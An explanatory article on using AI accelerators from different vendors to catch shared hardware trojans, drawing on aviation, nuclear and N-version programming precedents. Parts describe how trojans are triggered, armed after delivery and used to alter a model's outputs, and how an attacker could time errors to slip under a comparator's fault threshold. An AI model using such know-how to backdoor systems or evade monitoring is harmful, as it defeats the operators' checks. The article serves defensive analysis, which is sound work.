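# Using AI accelerators from different vendors to guard against shared hardware trojans

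## Why do identical chips fail to catch a hardware trojan?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), and others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A large data center can hold tens of thousands of accelerators, often all of one model. A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip before delivery that stays dormant until a particular condition occurs.

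An operator who distrusts a chip can repeat its work on a second one and compare the answers. A second chip of the same kind is the cheaper option, but if both chips carry the same trojan, they may give the same wrong answer. One proposed remedy is a cross-vendor check, which repeats the computation on another company's accelerator.

### Where someone can alter a chip

Very few chips come from a single company. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe an industry in which design houses, manufacturers, suppliers of licensed circuit blocks and makers of design software are separate firms, any of which may have a motive to tamper. They add that a government might press a manufacturer or designer to alter products bound for overseas. Roughly in order, the opportunities are:

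- Design. Engineers describe the circuit in a programming-like language. An insider can add to that description, and so can an outsider who intercepts the files as one company sends them to another.
- Licensed blocks. Vendors buy finished portions of a chip from specialist firms instead of designing everything themselves. The buyer often cannot read what is inside.
- Design tools. Software turns the description into logic gates and then into a physical layout. A corrupted tool could add circuitry that no engineer wrote.
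- The foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It receives the whole layout and could change it before making the masks, the stencils that print the circuit onto silicon.
- Packaging. Another plant mounts the silicon on a carrier, in accelerators usually alongside stacks of memory, and could swap or add a part.

*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) reports that one rogue participant in a chip's design or manufacture is often enough to insert a trojan. The stage at which this happens affects how many chips carry the trojan. A change to the design or the masks goes into every chip, whereas someone at a packaging plant might reach only one batch. A second chip of the same model from a different batch therefore gives some protection against late tampering but almost none against early tampering.

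Engineers describe a trojan by its trigger (the condition that activates it) and its payload (what it then does). A trigger might be a date or a rare value in the data. An infected chip gets through factory testing because its trigger is rare. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion random numbers a second will need almost 600 years, on average, to hit it.

A trojan's payload can corrupt a result, leak the model to an outsider, or shut the chip down. Comparing results between chips only helps detect corruption. A chip that leaks a model while computing correctly will pass every comparison, even against a chip from a different vendor.

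### What duplication and voting can do

Duplication runs a computation on two units and sends both results to a comparator, which checks whether they agree. Each run is called a replica. When the replicas disagree, the operator knows that something went wrong but not which unit is at fault. Triplication adds a third replica and a vote, so if one unit gives a wrong result, the other two outvote it and the system continues with the right answer.

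Both methods work well against faults that affect one unit at a time, such as a worn transistor or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. Such faults can do a lot of damage in AI. In *AI's hidden attack surface*, Osborne (2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. If that happened to one of two replicas, the comparator would flag it almost immediately.

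The arithmetic behind this is short. The chance that an error slips past a pair of chips is

P(undetected error) = P(first chip wrong) × P(second chip wrong in the same way, given that the first is wrong).

Suppose each of two chips gets one computation in a million wrong, at random and independently of the other. Both are then wrong on the same computation only once in a trillion, and comparing their outputs misses the error only if they also produce the same wrong value. Duplication works because the second chip is very unlikely to be wrong when the first is. When both chips carry the same trojan and receive the same triggering input, that probability is 1, so the second chip doubles the cost without reducing the risk of this error. Reliability engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly redundant units fail in the same way.

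As a simplified example, suppose a language model is reviewing a piece of software and is about to write either "safe" or "unsafe". It first computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). On a chip without a trojan, "safe" gets 2.1 and "unsafe" gets 3.4, so the model writes "unsafe". Suppose that chips of design A carry a trojan. Its trigger is a certain string in the input, and its payload adds 2.0 to the score for "safe". When the string appears, "safe" gets 4.1 and the model approves the software. Designs B and C come from other vendors and do not have this trojan.

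| Replicas | Scores for "safe" | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 4.1, 4.1 | The comparator finds no difference and passes the wrong answer |
| A and B | 4.1, 2.1 | The comparator reports a mismatch but cannot tell which chip is wrong |
| A, A and B | 4.1, 4.1, 2.1 | A majority vote picks the wrong answer |
| A, B and C | 4.1, 2.1, 2.1 | A majority vote picks the right answer |

The swap in the second row is design diversity: units with different designs, or from different makers, perform the same function. It's worth noticing how little it asks of chip B. B need not be trustworthy in general, and might well contain a trojan of its own. The comparison exposes A's error unless B goes wrong on the same input and in a matching way. (Honest chips of different designs also differ slightly in rounding, so a real comparator has to accept small gaps. A gap of 2.0 in a logit is not small.)

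In the third row, the two infected chips outvote the clean one. An operator who owns many A chips and buys a few B chips as a check might miss this and think voting is safer because it uses more hardware. With a mixed set like this, the sensible policy is to treat any disagreement between designs as an alarm, and to let a majority decide only when the voting chips are really different from one another.

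A second identical chip can still catch some trojans. If the trigger depends on something that differs between the two chips, such as a serial number or a count of the operations each has performed, one chip may produce a wrong output while the other does not, and the comparator will detect the mismatch. An attacker who expects duplication will avoid such triggers. A trigger in the input data will activate in both chips even if the attacker did not plan for duplication, because both receive the same input.

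### A backup that failed for the same reason

Identical units can also fail together without an attacker, as they did in a 1996 rocket accident. On 4 June, the first Ariane 5, a European launcher, veered off its path about 40 seconds into the launch sequence and broke up. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran beside it as a backup. The main flight computer was supposed to switch to the backup if the active unit failed.

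The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single number conversion. Software in each unit tried to store a 64-bit floating-point number as a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal velocity much more slowly early in its flight, and on Ariane 5 the number was too large to fit. The software raised an error and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required.

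The backup had already stopped for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle, so the flight computer had nothing to switch to. It treated diagnostic output from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The faulty calculation was part of a routine for aligning the unit on the launch pad, which served no purpose after lift-off.

The Board attributed the decision to shut down to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". Shutting down a unit is reasonable after a random failure, because the backup is almost certainly healthy. But a design fault is present in both units, so the same rule shuts down both.

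The parallel with trojans has limits. The Ariane units reported their failure, whereas a trojan that corrupts results is useful to an attacker only if it goes undetected. A backup from another supplier also might not have saved the flight. The specification for the units left out the Ariane 5 trajectory, so a second team working from the same document could have made the same assumption about horizontal velocity. The accident is good evidence that identical units share the same faults, but weaker evidence for any particular remedy.

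### What researchers have shown in neural network accelerators

Clements and Lao presented their 2018 paper as the first to apply hardware trojans to neural networks. They used a small test case, seven-layer networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. By altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer, they could make the network read a chosen input as a digit of the attacker's choice, and running the network on the test images did not reveal the tampering. They assumed an attacker in the supply chain who knows the network's structure and all its weights (the numbers a network learns in training), but not the training or test data. An attacker could plausibly know the structure and weights if the designer has wired a finished network permanently into the chip.

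Building a trojan around a known model is much less plausible for a data center, because general-purpose accelerators run whatever model the customer loads, and often nobody has trained that model yet when the chip goes to the foundry. Warnecke and colleagues studied this harder case. Their attacker needs access twice. The attacker first puts a programmable trojan into the accelerator during design or manufacture. Once the accelerator is in use, the attacker obtains the model running on it, works out a small set of altered weights, and loads these into the trojan. The chip then computes with the altered weights, while the customer's copy of the model stays unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that this attack takes considerable capabilities, which they consider within reach of states and multinational corporations.

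The researchers tested the trojan on a commercial accelerator design from the chip company Xilinx, running on a reconfigurable chip, with a network that recognizes traffic signs. They wanted the network to read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a certain pattern covering 6.25% of the image appeared. Changing 30 of the model's parameters, 0.069% by the paper's count, achieved this in 78.15% of cases. Further changes raised the rate to about 83%, where it levelled off. The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuitry by 0.24% and added no running time. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at around 94%, the same as the untampered network scored once its numbers were compressed to the 8-bit form that the accelerator uses.

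The number of parameters an attacker must change doesn't seem to grow in proportion to the network's size. For a face-recognition task in which the attacker could alter more than 10 million parameters, the researchers found a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a chosen pattern sets off) that needed only five changes. This result is about the model and didn't involve a hardware trojan. Backdoors also kept a high success rate when the researchers trained the underlying model further, as an owner might do in a routine update.

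Two units of this accelerator with the same altered weights would both classify the stop sign as right-of-way, so a comparator would find no mismatch. However, the attacker has to load the weights after delivery, and Warnecke and colleagues imagine one who puts the trojan into every vehicle but arms it only in selected ones. If the attacker has armed only one of two replicas, comparing identical chips does catch the trojan. That seems unlikely in a data center, where operators tend to send the same update to every machine, so an attacker who can arm one accelerator through an update can probably arm the other.

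Most other defenses work poorly against such a trojan. Checking the model's files, even cryptographically, finds nothing because the files are intact, and accuracy tests find nothing either. Engineers sometimes look for trojans by comparing a suspect chip with one known to be clean, but if the designer or a supplier inserted the trojan, there may be no clean chip. They can also image a chip layer by layer under an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit, but Warnecke and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice; even a state that could afford it could not do it for many samples. A team at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, where several of the paper's authors worked, is looking for ways to detect tampering by physically opening chips, according to the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *Chips unter Kontrolle?*.

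The paper does not rule out comparing the accelerator with a different system, by running the same compressed model in software, away from the accelerator, and comparing many outputs. A cross-vendor check works the same way, but the second machine is faster. According to the paper, a mismatch would reveal neither the backdoor nor its trigger. A comparison can also catch the trojan only on inputs that contain the trigger, so an operator who checks one answer in a thousand will probably miss an attack that happens once.

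Neither experiment involved a data-center GPU or a large language model. Warnecke and colleagues argue that their attack would also work on Google's TPU, whose architecture resembles the Xilinx design. The argument is reasonable, but neither paper includes a test of it.

### The public record on commercial AI chips

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly demonstrated a trojan in an AI accelerator as its vendor shipped it. The Xilinx experiment used a commercial design, but the researchers inserted the trojan themselves.

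The most prominent allegation concerns NVIDIA's H20, a chip for the Chinese market that complied with American export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over what it called "backdoor safety risks" and demanded explanations and documents (Fortune, 2025). The regulator said it was worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. It cited unnamed American AI experts, who it said had revealed that NVIDIA's chips contain mature technology for both, and calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips (TRT World, 2025). Such a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

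NVIDIA denied it the same day and again later in a company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a secret control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Even so, within two weeks Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). An accusation and a denial are both easy to make, and neither is a measurement of a chip. Comparing results would also not address the alleged payloads, because a tracked chip still computes correctly.

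The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025 that is behind part of the Chinese complaint, is still under consideration. It would require some way to verify where advanced AI chips are, possibly by having them answer location signals. The chip industry's US trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that NVIDIA staff told him privately that they could do it. His statement comes from an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A location feature that Congress debates openly is not a trojan, and Foster's account of what NVIDIA could build is not evidence that the H20 contains such a feature.

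Osborne's survey of hardware threats to AI, from the end of November 2026, lists memory bit flips, firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips. These are real problems, but none is a trojan in a genuine accelerator. It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of a confirmed case is, because if Warnecke and colleagues are right about how difficult detection is, the public record would look much the same whether such trojans were absent or present but undetected.

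## How do aircraft and nuclear plants use dissimilar computers?

No trojan has been confirmed in a commercial accelerator, so practical experience of design diversity comes mostly from aircraft and nuclear plants, which have used dissimilar computers for decades. Their engineers worried mainly about accidental design mistakes, but these affect all identical units, as a shared trojan does, so part of what they learned also applies to trojans.

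### The Boeing 777: one program on three kinds of processor

On older airliners, cables connect the pilot's controls to the hydraulics that move the elevators, rudder and other control surfaces. A fly-by-wire aircraft uses computers and electrical signals instead. The 777 was Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner. In *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, Boeing engineer Yeh (1998) describes triple redundancy as central to the system, which has three sets of computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths.

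The 777 has three primary flight computers, called channels, and each channel contains three computing units, called lanes. All nine lanes work out the same commands at the same time. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, describes how the system gets from nine results to one:

1. The three lanes in a channel compare their outputs. If one lane's output is wrong, the other two declare it failed. One lane acts as master and transmits for the channel.
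2. The three channels exchange their commands for each actuator (the device that moves a control surface). Each channel takes the middle of the three values and sends that on.
3. Four separate electronic units turn the commands into the analog signals that drive the actuators.

Suppose the channels command elevator angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees. The middle value is 2.1, so the faulty 9.0 does no more harm than 2.2 would have. Taking the middle value also avoids having to decide how large a difference counts as a fault, unless only two values are left. Bartley gives the example of radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The computers normally use the middle of three readings, but if one altimeter has failed and the other two differ by more than a preset amount, the computers discard both remaining readings.

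The three lanes in each channel have different processors and different compilers (a compiler translates a program into a processor's own instructions), according to Yeh's Boeing patent application, *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (2005). A design flaw in one kind of processor would affect three of the nine lanes, but only one in each channel, where the other two lanes would outvote it. Bartley calls the nine lanes identical, presumably because they all do the same job. Two other engineers who worked on the 777 agree with Yeh that there were three kinds of processor.

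Boeing originally planned to have the 777's program written in three languages, according to Hill's *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* (1997). *Boeing 777* (2002), by Pilgrim, an engineer at the supplier BAE Systems, lists them as C, Ada and PL/M. Boeing then decided to use a single Ada program for all three processors. *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications*, by Siewiorek and Narasimhan, adds that three different Ada compilers translated it. The lanes therefore had different processors and compilers but the same requirements and source code.

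Yeh's 1998 paper, as quoted by a contributor called Bernd on a pilots' forum, gives Boeing's reasons. University experiments had found that separately written programs can contain similar errors. In Boeing's own experience, the most common source of error was wrong or misunderstood requirements. Close contact between programmers and the people who write the requirements is a good way to catch such errors, but separate programming teams have to work in isolation to stay independent. Three isolated teams might well have all implemented the same wrong requirement.

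The decision was controversial. Hill recalls that experts quoted in the trade paper *Computer Weekly* accused Boeing of having "defied the principles" of dissimilar redundancy. Hill himself thinks both approaches have advantages and disadvantages. Boeing doesn't seem to have been trying to save money, at least at first, because changing course when it did raised its short-term costs.

The 777 is the closest precedent in this section for a cross-vendor check. An AI operator would likewise run one program, the model, on different chips through different compilers and compare the results. The check would also have a similar gap, because if someone has tampered with the model itself, every uncompromised chip will reproduce the tampered behavior and the results will still match.

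### Airbus: different software in each half, different hardware in reserve

Airbus made nearly the opposite choice. In the A320, which entered service in 1988, and in later fly-by-wire Airbuses, each flight control computer has two halves. One half commands a control surface and the other monitors it. If their results diverge significantly, relays cut the computer off from the actuators and another computer, already running, takes over. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes this design. According to Siewiorek and Narasimhan, the computer disconnects only if the difference exceeds a preset threshold for long enough.

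Each aircraft also carries two types of computer. On the A320, they came from different suppliers (Yeh, 2016, *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers*). Thomson-CSF made two elevator and aileron computers with Motorola processors, and Sfena and Aerospatiale made three spoiler and elevator computers with Intel processors. The spoiler and elevator computers perform a simpler version of the job, with fewer protective functions, and Traverse and colleagues think this makes them more robust. Separate teams wrote the software for the different computers.

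The two halves of an Airbus computer use the same type of processor. Traverse and colleagues write that both halves have basically the same hardware design and differ only in their software.

| | Boeing 777, between lanes of a channel | Airbus, between halves of a computer | Airbus, between types of computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions | Same | Different (command and monitoring) | Different (full and simplified) |
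| Source code | Same | Different | Different |
| Processor | Different | Same | Different |
| Role of the second unit | Compares and votes | Compares | Takes over after a failure |

The last two rows matter most for hardware trojans. The 777 compares results from different processors, while Airbus compares results from processors of the same kind within each computer and keeps computers with other processors in reserve. Those reserves only help if a failure is detected. If a trojan in the Motorola processor skewed both halves of an A320 elevator and aileron computer in the same way, their results would still agree, so the computer would stay in control and the Intel machines would never take over. The two halves run different software, which makes this less likely because a trigger that occurs in one program might not occur in the other, but that depends on the trigger.

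Traverse and colleagues report two such failures in service. On an A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and the aircraft lost both of its elevator-and-aileron computers. A batch of these computers turned out to contain a component whose temperature range did not match the specification. On an A340 flight, an unusual failure of a single component blocked all three primary computers until a reset cleared it. The engineers say that the second type of computer was useful in both cases. The A320 incident is especially relevant to supply chains because the common cause was a faulty part in one batch rather than a software error. However, the computers stopped working in both cases, so neither is evidence that the arrangement would catch a computer that keeps running but gives wrong answers.

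Airbus also found that as the number of component suppliers fell, two design teams choosing parts independently became more likely to pick some of the same ones. It therefore had the teams agree to use different components. NVIDIA and Google have no comparable agreement, so a customer who buys from both has to find out which parts they share.

The A320 had different suppliers, but not all Airbus aircraft also did. Yeh's 2016 talk lists two generations of Intel processor on the first A330s and A340s, the 80386 in the primary computers and the 80286 in the secondary ones. Airbus designed these computers itself. It returned to processors from different families on the later A340-500 and A340-600, and also used them on the A380.

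Neither Boeing nor Airbus relied on dissimilar digital computers alone. On the 777, pilots can still control two spoiler panels by cable and trim the tail mechanically. The A320 has mechanical links to the rudder and the adjustable tailplane. On the A380, Airbus replaced the last mechanical links with an analog electronic backup. The A350's backup is digital, but it is still entirely separate from the normal system and has its own power supply. These backups do less than the main computers, and much of their value comes from being simple.

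### Nuclear plants and the argument over how much diversity is enough

Nuclear plants have several copies of the reactor protection system, which monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down if they leave safe limits. When plants began replacing analog circuits with software, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became concerned that one defect could disable every copy at once, a common-mode failure. Its 1993 policy, summarized in NRC slides, requires applicants to assess whether their design has enough diversity and to analyze a common-mode failure for each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of performing that function or an adequate substitute. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that do not depend on the protection computers.

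Two technical reports for the NRC explain what counts as "different". NUREG/CR-6303, from 1994, distinguishes six kinds of diversity:

- Design: different approaches to the same problem, such as analog and digital circuits.
- Equipment: products from different manufacturers, or different product lines from one manufacturer.
- Functional: different physical means to the same end. Control rods can stop a reactor, and so can boron in the cooling water.
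- Human: different people or companies doing the design work.
- Signal: measurements of different quantities, for example pressure in one system and temperature in the other.
- Software: different programs, algorithms or languages.

By this list, a cross-vendor check provides equipment and human diversity, a good deal of design diversity and a little software diversity. It provides no functional or signal diversity, because both chips run the same model on the same input.

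The second report, NUREG/CR-7007 from 2010, addresses how much diversity is enough. It offers three strategies, each combining a difference in technology with other kinds of diversity. The first pairs fundamentally different technologies, such as analog and digital. The second pairs clearly different digital approaches, such as an ordinary microprocessor and a chip whose circuits the buyer configures. The third and mildest pairs different architectures within one approach, such as two makes of microprocessor. Checking one vendor's GPU against another's would fall under the third strategy. Checking a GPU against a TPU might count as a bigger difference, but both are digital chips doing the same matrix arithmetic.

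Under the 1993 policy, a plant often needed a second automatic system. The industry has long objected that this system adds costs, has to be designed, licensed, tested and maintained, and can itself malfunction, perhaps shutting down a healthy reactor. While NRC staff were considering a change to the policy, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, sent the regulator a white paper on it with a letter from the institute's technical advisor (Campbell, 2022, *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*).

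In August 2022 the NRC's executive director for operations asked the commissioners to widen the policy to accept risk-informed approaches, "including not providing any diverse automatic actuation of safety functions" (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*, SECY-22-0076). A plant could keep to the old approach or take the new one (NRC, *Proposed Expanded Policy for Digital I&C CCFs*). The Commission approved the expansion in 2023 (NRC, *SRM-SECY-22-0076*), and its staff added the new option to their review guidance in 2024 (NRC, *Branch Technical Position 7-19*, Revision 9).

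A risk-informed argument is based on how often a failure would matter and how bad it would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant needs a certain safety function once in ten years, and that a software defect would disable every copy one time in 10,000. The function would then be unavailable when needed about once in 100,000 years. If the consequences are limited, or operators have time to act by hand, a second automatic system may not be worth its cost and complications.

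The expansion did not reject diversity. Regulators in different countries all recognize a need for some protection against common failures but accept different ways of demonstrating it, as Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reported. The industry's objection also has some support from aviation. Traverse and colleagues mention that monitoring can burden airlines when it is too "talkative", meaning that it reports too many faults. Yeh's patent application calls the 777's arrangement expensive and proposes two dissimilar lanes per channel instead of three, but it keeps the different processors and compilers.

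The risk-informed option is hard to apply to trojans. The calculation above assumes that the defect and the emergency would coincide only by chance, but an attacker can arrange for them to coincide.

### How an AI cluster differs

The most obvious difference between flight computers and AI accelerators is the size of the computation. The A380's primary flight computers run at less than 100 megahertz, according to Yeh's 2016 talk. A current data-center accelerator can perform around a quadrillion low-precision operations a second, or about ten million per clock cycle of the Airbus processor, and a large training run occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks. Boeing could have nine lanes calculate every command because the calculation was small. Few AI operators will want to repeat everything on a second vendor's hardware. They will more likely check a sample and leave most of the work unchecked,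 which no flight computer does.

AI operators have more time to respond to a fault than aircraft systems do. Siewiorek and Narasimhan write that aircraft systems must handle problems within milliseconds, whereas commercial computer systems often have outages of an hour or more. An aircraft can't stop in flight while someone investigates a fault, so its computers must keep producing correct results. That is why the 777 has three lanes per channel. In Yeh's two-lane design, a channel whose lanes disagree can only drop out and leave control to the other channels.

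Many AI tasks can acceptably be stopped when replicas disagree, because the operator can hold back an answer or return a training run to a copy saved before the mismatch. For these tasks, two dissimilar replicas and a rule to stop when they disagree may be enough. Reactor protection is similar in that shutting down is usually the safe response, although the fuel still needs cooling afterwards. This approach works only if the operator waits for the comparison to finish before acting on the AI's output. If a model has already approved a payment or changed a live computer system, an operator who learns of a mismatch an hour later can only repair the damage.

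The outputs of aircraft and reactor computers are also much simpler to compare than those of a language model. A flight computer produces one number for each actuator, and a small error in it is harmless. A protection system's main output is whether to shut down the reactor. Fixed thresholds work well for both. A language model generates text one token at a time, choosing each token after computing a logit for each of perhaps 100,000 possibilities, and a small change in the logits can alter the choice and all the text after it.

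Flight computers can also tolerate brief disagreements. In Yeh's patent application, the comparator keeps a running error count for each pair of lanes. A difference above the threshold adds a fixed amount to the count, a smaller difference subtracts a fixed amount, and the comparator reports a fault only when the count passes a limit. For example, if each mismatch adds 3, each match subtracts 1 and the limit is 10, four mismatches in a row bring the count to 12 and trigger a fault report. A lane that mismatches on every fourth comparison never triggers one, because the three matches in between bring the count back to zero.

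This rule makes sense for an aircraft's elevator, which hardly moves before a new command arrives. It would work poorly for a language model reviewing software, where a single wrong token can change "unsafe" to "safe". An attacker who knew the rule could also space out the errors to stay below the limit.

Engineers designed these systems to guard against design mistakes rather than sabotage. Yeh writes of "generic errors", and the title of the NRC's guidance refers to "latent design defects". Traverse and colleagues remark that the same measures also give valuable protection against malicious faults and attacks, on top of ordinary security. This is plausible, because if an attacker can alter only one kind of processor, its outputs go through the same vote as those of a processor with a design flaw. But their paper makes the claim in a single sentence and doesn't test it. Aviation rules also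 require any combination of failures with catastrophic consequences to be extremely improbable, which engineers interpret as one in a billion per flight hour. They can estimate this probability for parts that wear out from how often those parts fail, but there is no comparable rate for an attacker, who chooses whether and when to attack.

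## Do separately designed systems fail independently?

In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Estimates of how well this works usually assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in the best known of the university experiments on separately written programs, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

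### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar echoes, checks them against 15 conditions (for instance, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All 27 students worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project with one another. An earlier experiment had helped remove ambiguities from the requirements.

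Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from every program. They then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the 241 true-or-false results from each case with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million unusual radar events corresponds to about twenty years of real operation.

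The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the million cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases if the failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

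Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the average pair. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one California program failed on all of them too. The California program failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall, so if the two had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed on the same case.

Several students had made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180 degrees. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that programs also failed together because of mistakes that looked unrelated and were sometimes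 in quite different parts of the code.

Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one.

### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a founder of N-version programming, and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. They thought the programming process was casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small. They also cited a later UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. Avizienis also objected to the word "experiment", arguing that nobody could repeat the procedure.

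Knight and Leveson called that last remark "truly outrageous" in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had published the full requirements and procedure, and their programs failed less often than those in any of the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not published an analysis of how often programs failed on the same input, which is what a test of independence requires. Knight and Leveson also noted that the UCLA requirements ran to 64 pages partly because they dictated the algorithms, which left the six programs little room to differ.

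Their best evidence was a replication by a NASA-led group that included Kelly. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that the group collected the same kind of data by running 921,000 inputs through 20 programs written at four universities, and also rejected independence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Hatton later got a similar result in a partial replication with a different task, but also showed that several versions can be worth having even if they don't fail independently.

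The experiments refute the idea that keeping designers apart is enough to make their products fail independently. They don't show how often two accelerators will fail together, because student programs of a few hundred lines differ greatly from a modern chip.

Joseph argued that N-version programming gives a wrong result only if the failing programs make similar errors, because otherwise the voter detects a disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. That is right for an aircraft in flight, but an AI operator who can withhold an answer would accept a disagreement, so Joseph's objection matters more for a cross-vendor check than it did for aircraft. The distinction made no difference in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where voting on each of the 241 results separately gave the same outcome. Each result was either true or false, so two programs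 that got the same one wrong necessarily agreed. Two accidental errors in a number with many possible values, such as a logit, are much less likely to match.

### Why hard inputs make programs fail together

Some months before Knight and Leveson first presented their results, two NASA researchers explained why developing programs independently does not make their failures independent (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*).

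Imagine all the versions of a program that programmers might write, and let t(x) be the chance that a version picked at random from them fails on input x. Now pick two versions separately. On that one input they do fail independently, so the chance that both fail is t(x) × t(x). But nobody knows which input will come next, so the figure that matters is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Writing E for this average:

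P(one version fails) = E[t]

P(both versions fail) = E[t²]

The variance of t, which measures how much t differs from input to input, is by definition E[t²] − (E[t])². Rearranging gives

P(both versions fail) = (E[t])² + Var(t).

The first term is the probability that the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so they fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

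Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with t = 0.1, and that no version fails on the rest. A single version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. In fact, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as often. If one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other fails with probability 10% rather than 0.1%.

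Adding versions also helps less than it would if failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a majority vote of five versions would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs if failures were independent, but under their model it takes 17 versions to reach that rate. And if most possible versions fail on a particular input, adding voters makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

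### Designs with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions came from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for two different development methods, A and B, which might involve different languages, tools or kinds of testing. Each method has its own hard inputs, and the formula becomes

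P(both versions fail) = E[tA] × E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, zero if there is no such tendency, and negative if A's hard inputs tend to be easy for B. Keeping the numbers from the example above, so that each method has 1% hard inputs with a 10% chance of failure, the result depends on how far the hard inputs overlap:

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Chance that both fail | Covariance |
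|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | Positive |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 | Positive |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Zero |
| None | 0 | Negative |

So two different designs can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The correlation was positive in data from the Knight and Leveson programs. It was negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they describe as rather contrived.

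According to the review, diversity can also make a system less reliable. If method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a pair with one program from each can be less reliable than a pair from A. For a majority vote of three programs, one can construct cases in which using different methods reduces reliability.

A GPU and a TPU are products of different methods in this sense, because different engineers designed different circuits. The engineers' mistakes may well be in different places. They could still overlap, because some arithmetic is hard for any designer to get right, presumably including operations on numbers near the limits of a format. The formula doesn't give a value for the covariance, which has to be measured.

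### How often two faulty circuits give the same wrong output

For hardware, Mitra, Saxena and McCluskey (2002) proposed a more direct measure in *A design diversity metric and analysis of redundant systems*. Take one possible fault in the first circuit and one in the second, and count the inputs on which the two faulty circuits give the same wrong output. The diversity for that pair of faults is

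d = 1 − (inputs with the same wrong output) / (all possible inputs).

Averaging d over all pairs of faults, with likelier pairs counting for more, gives the diversity of the two designs.

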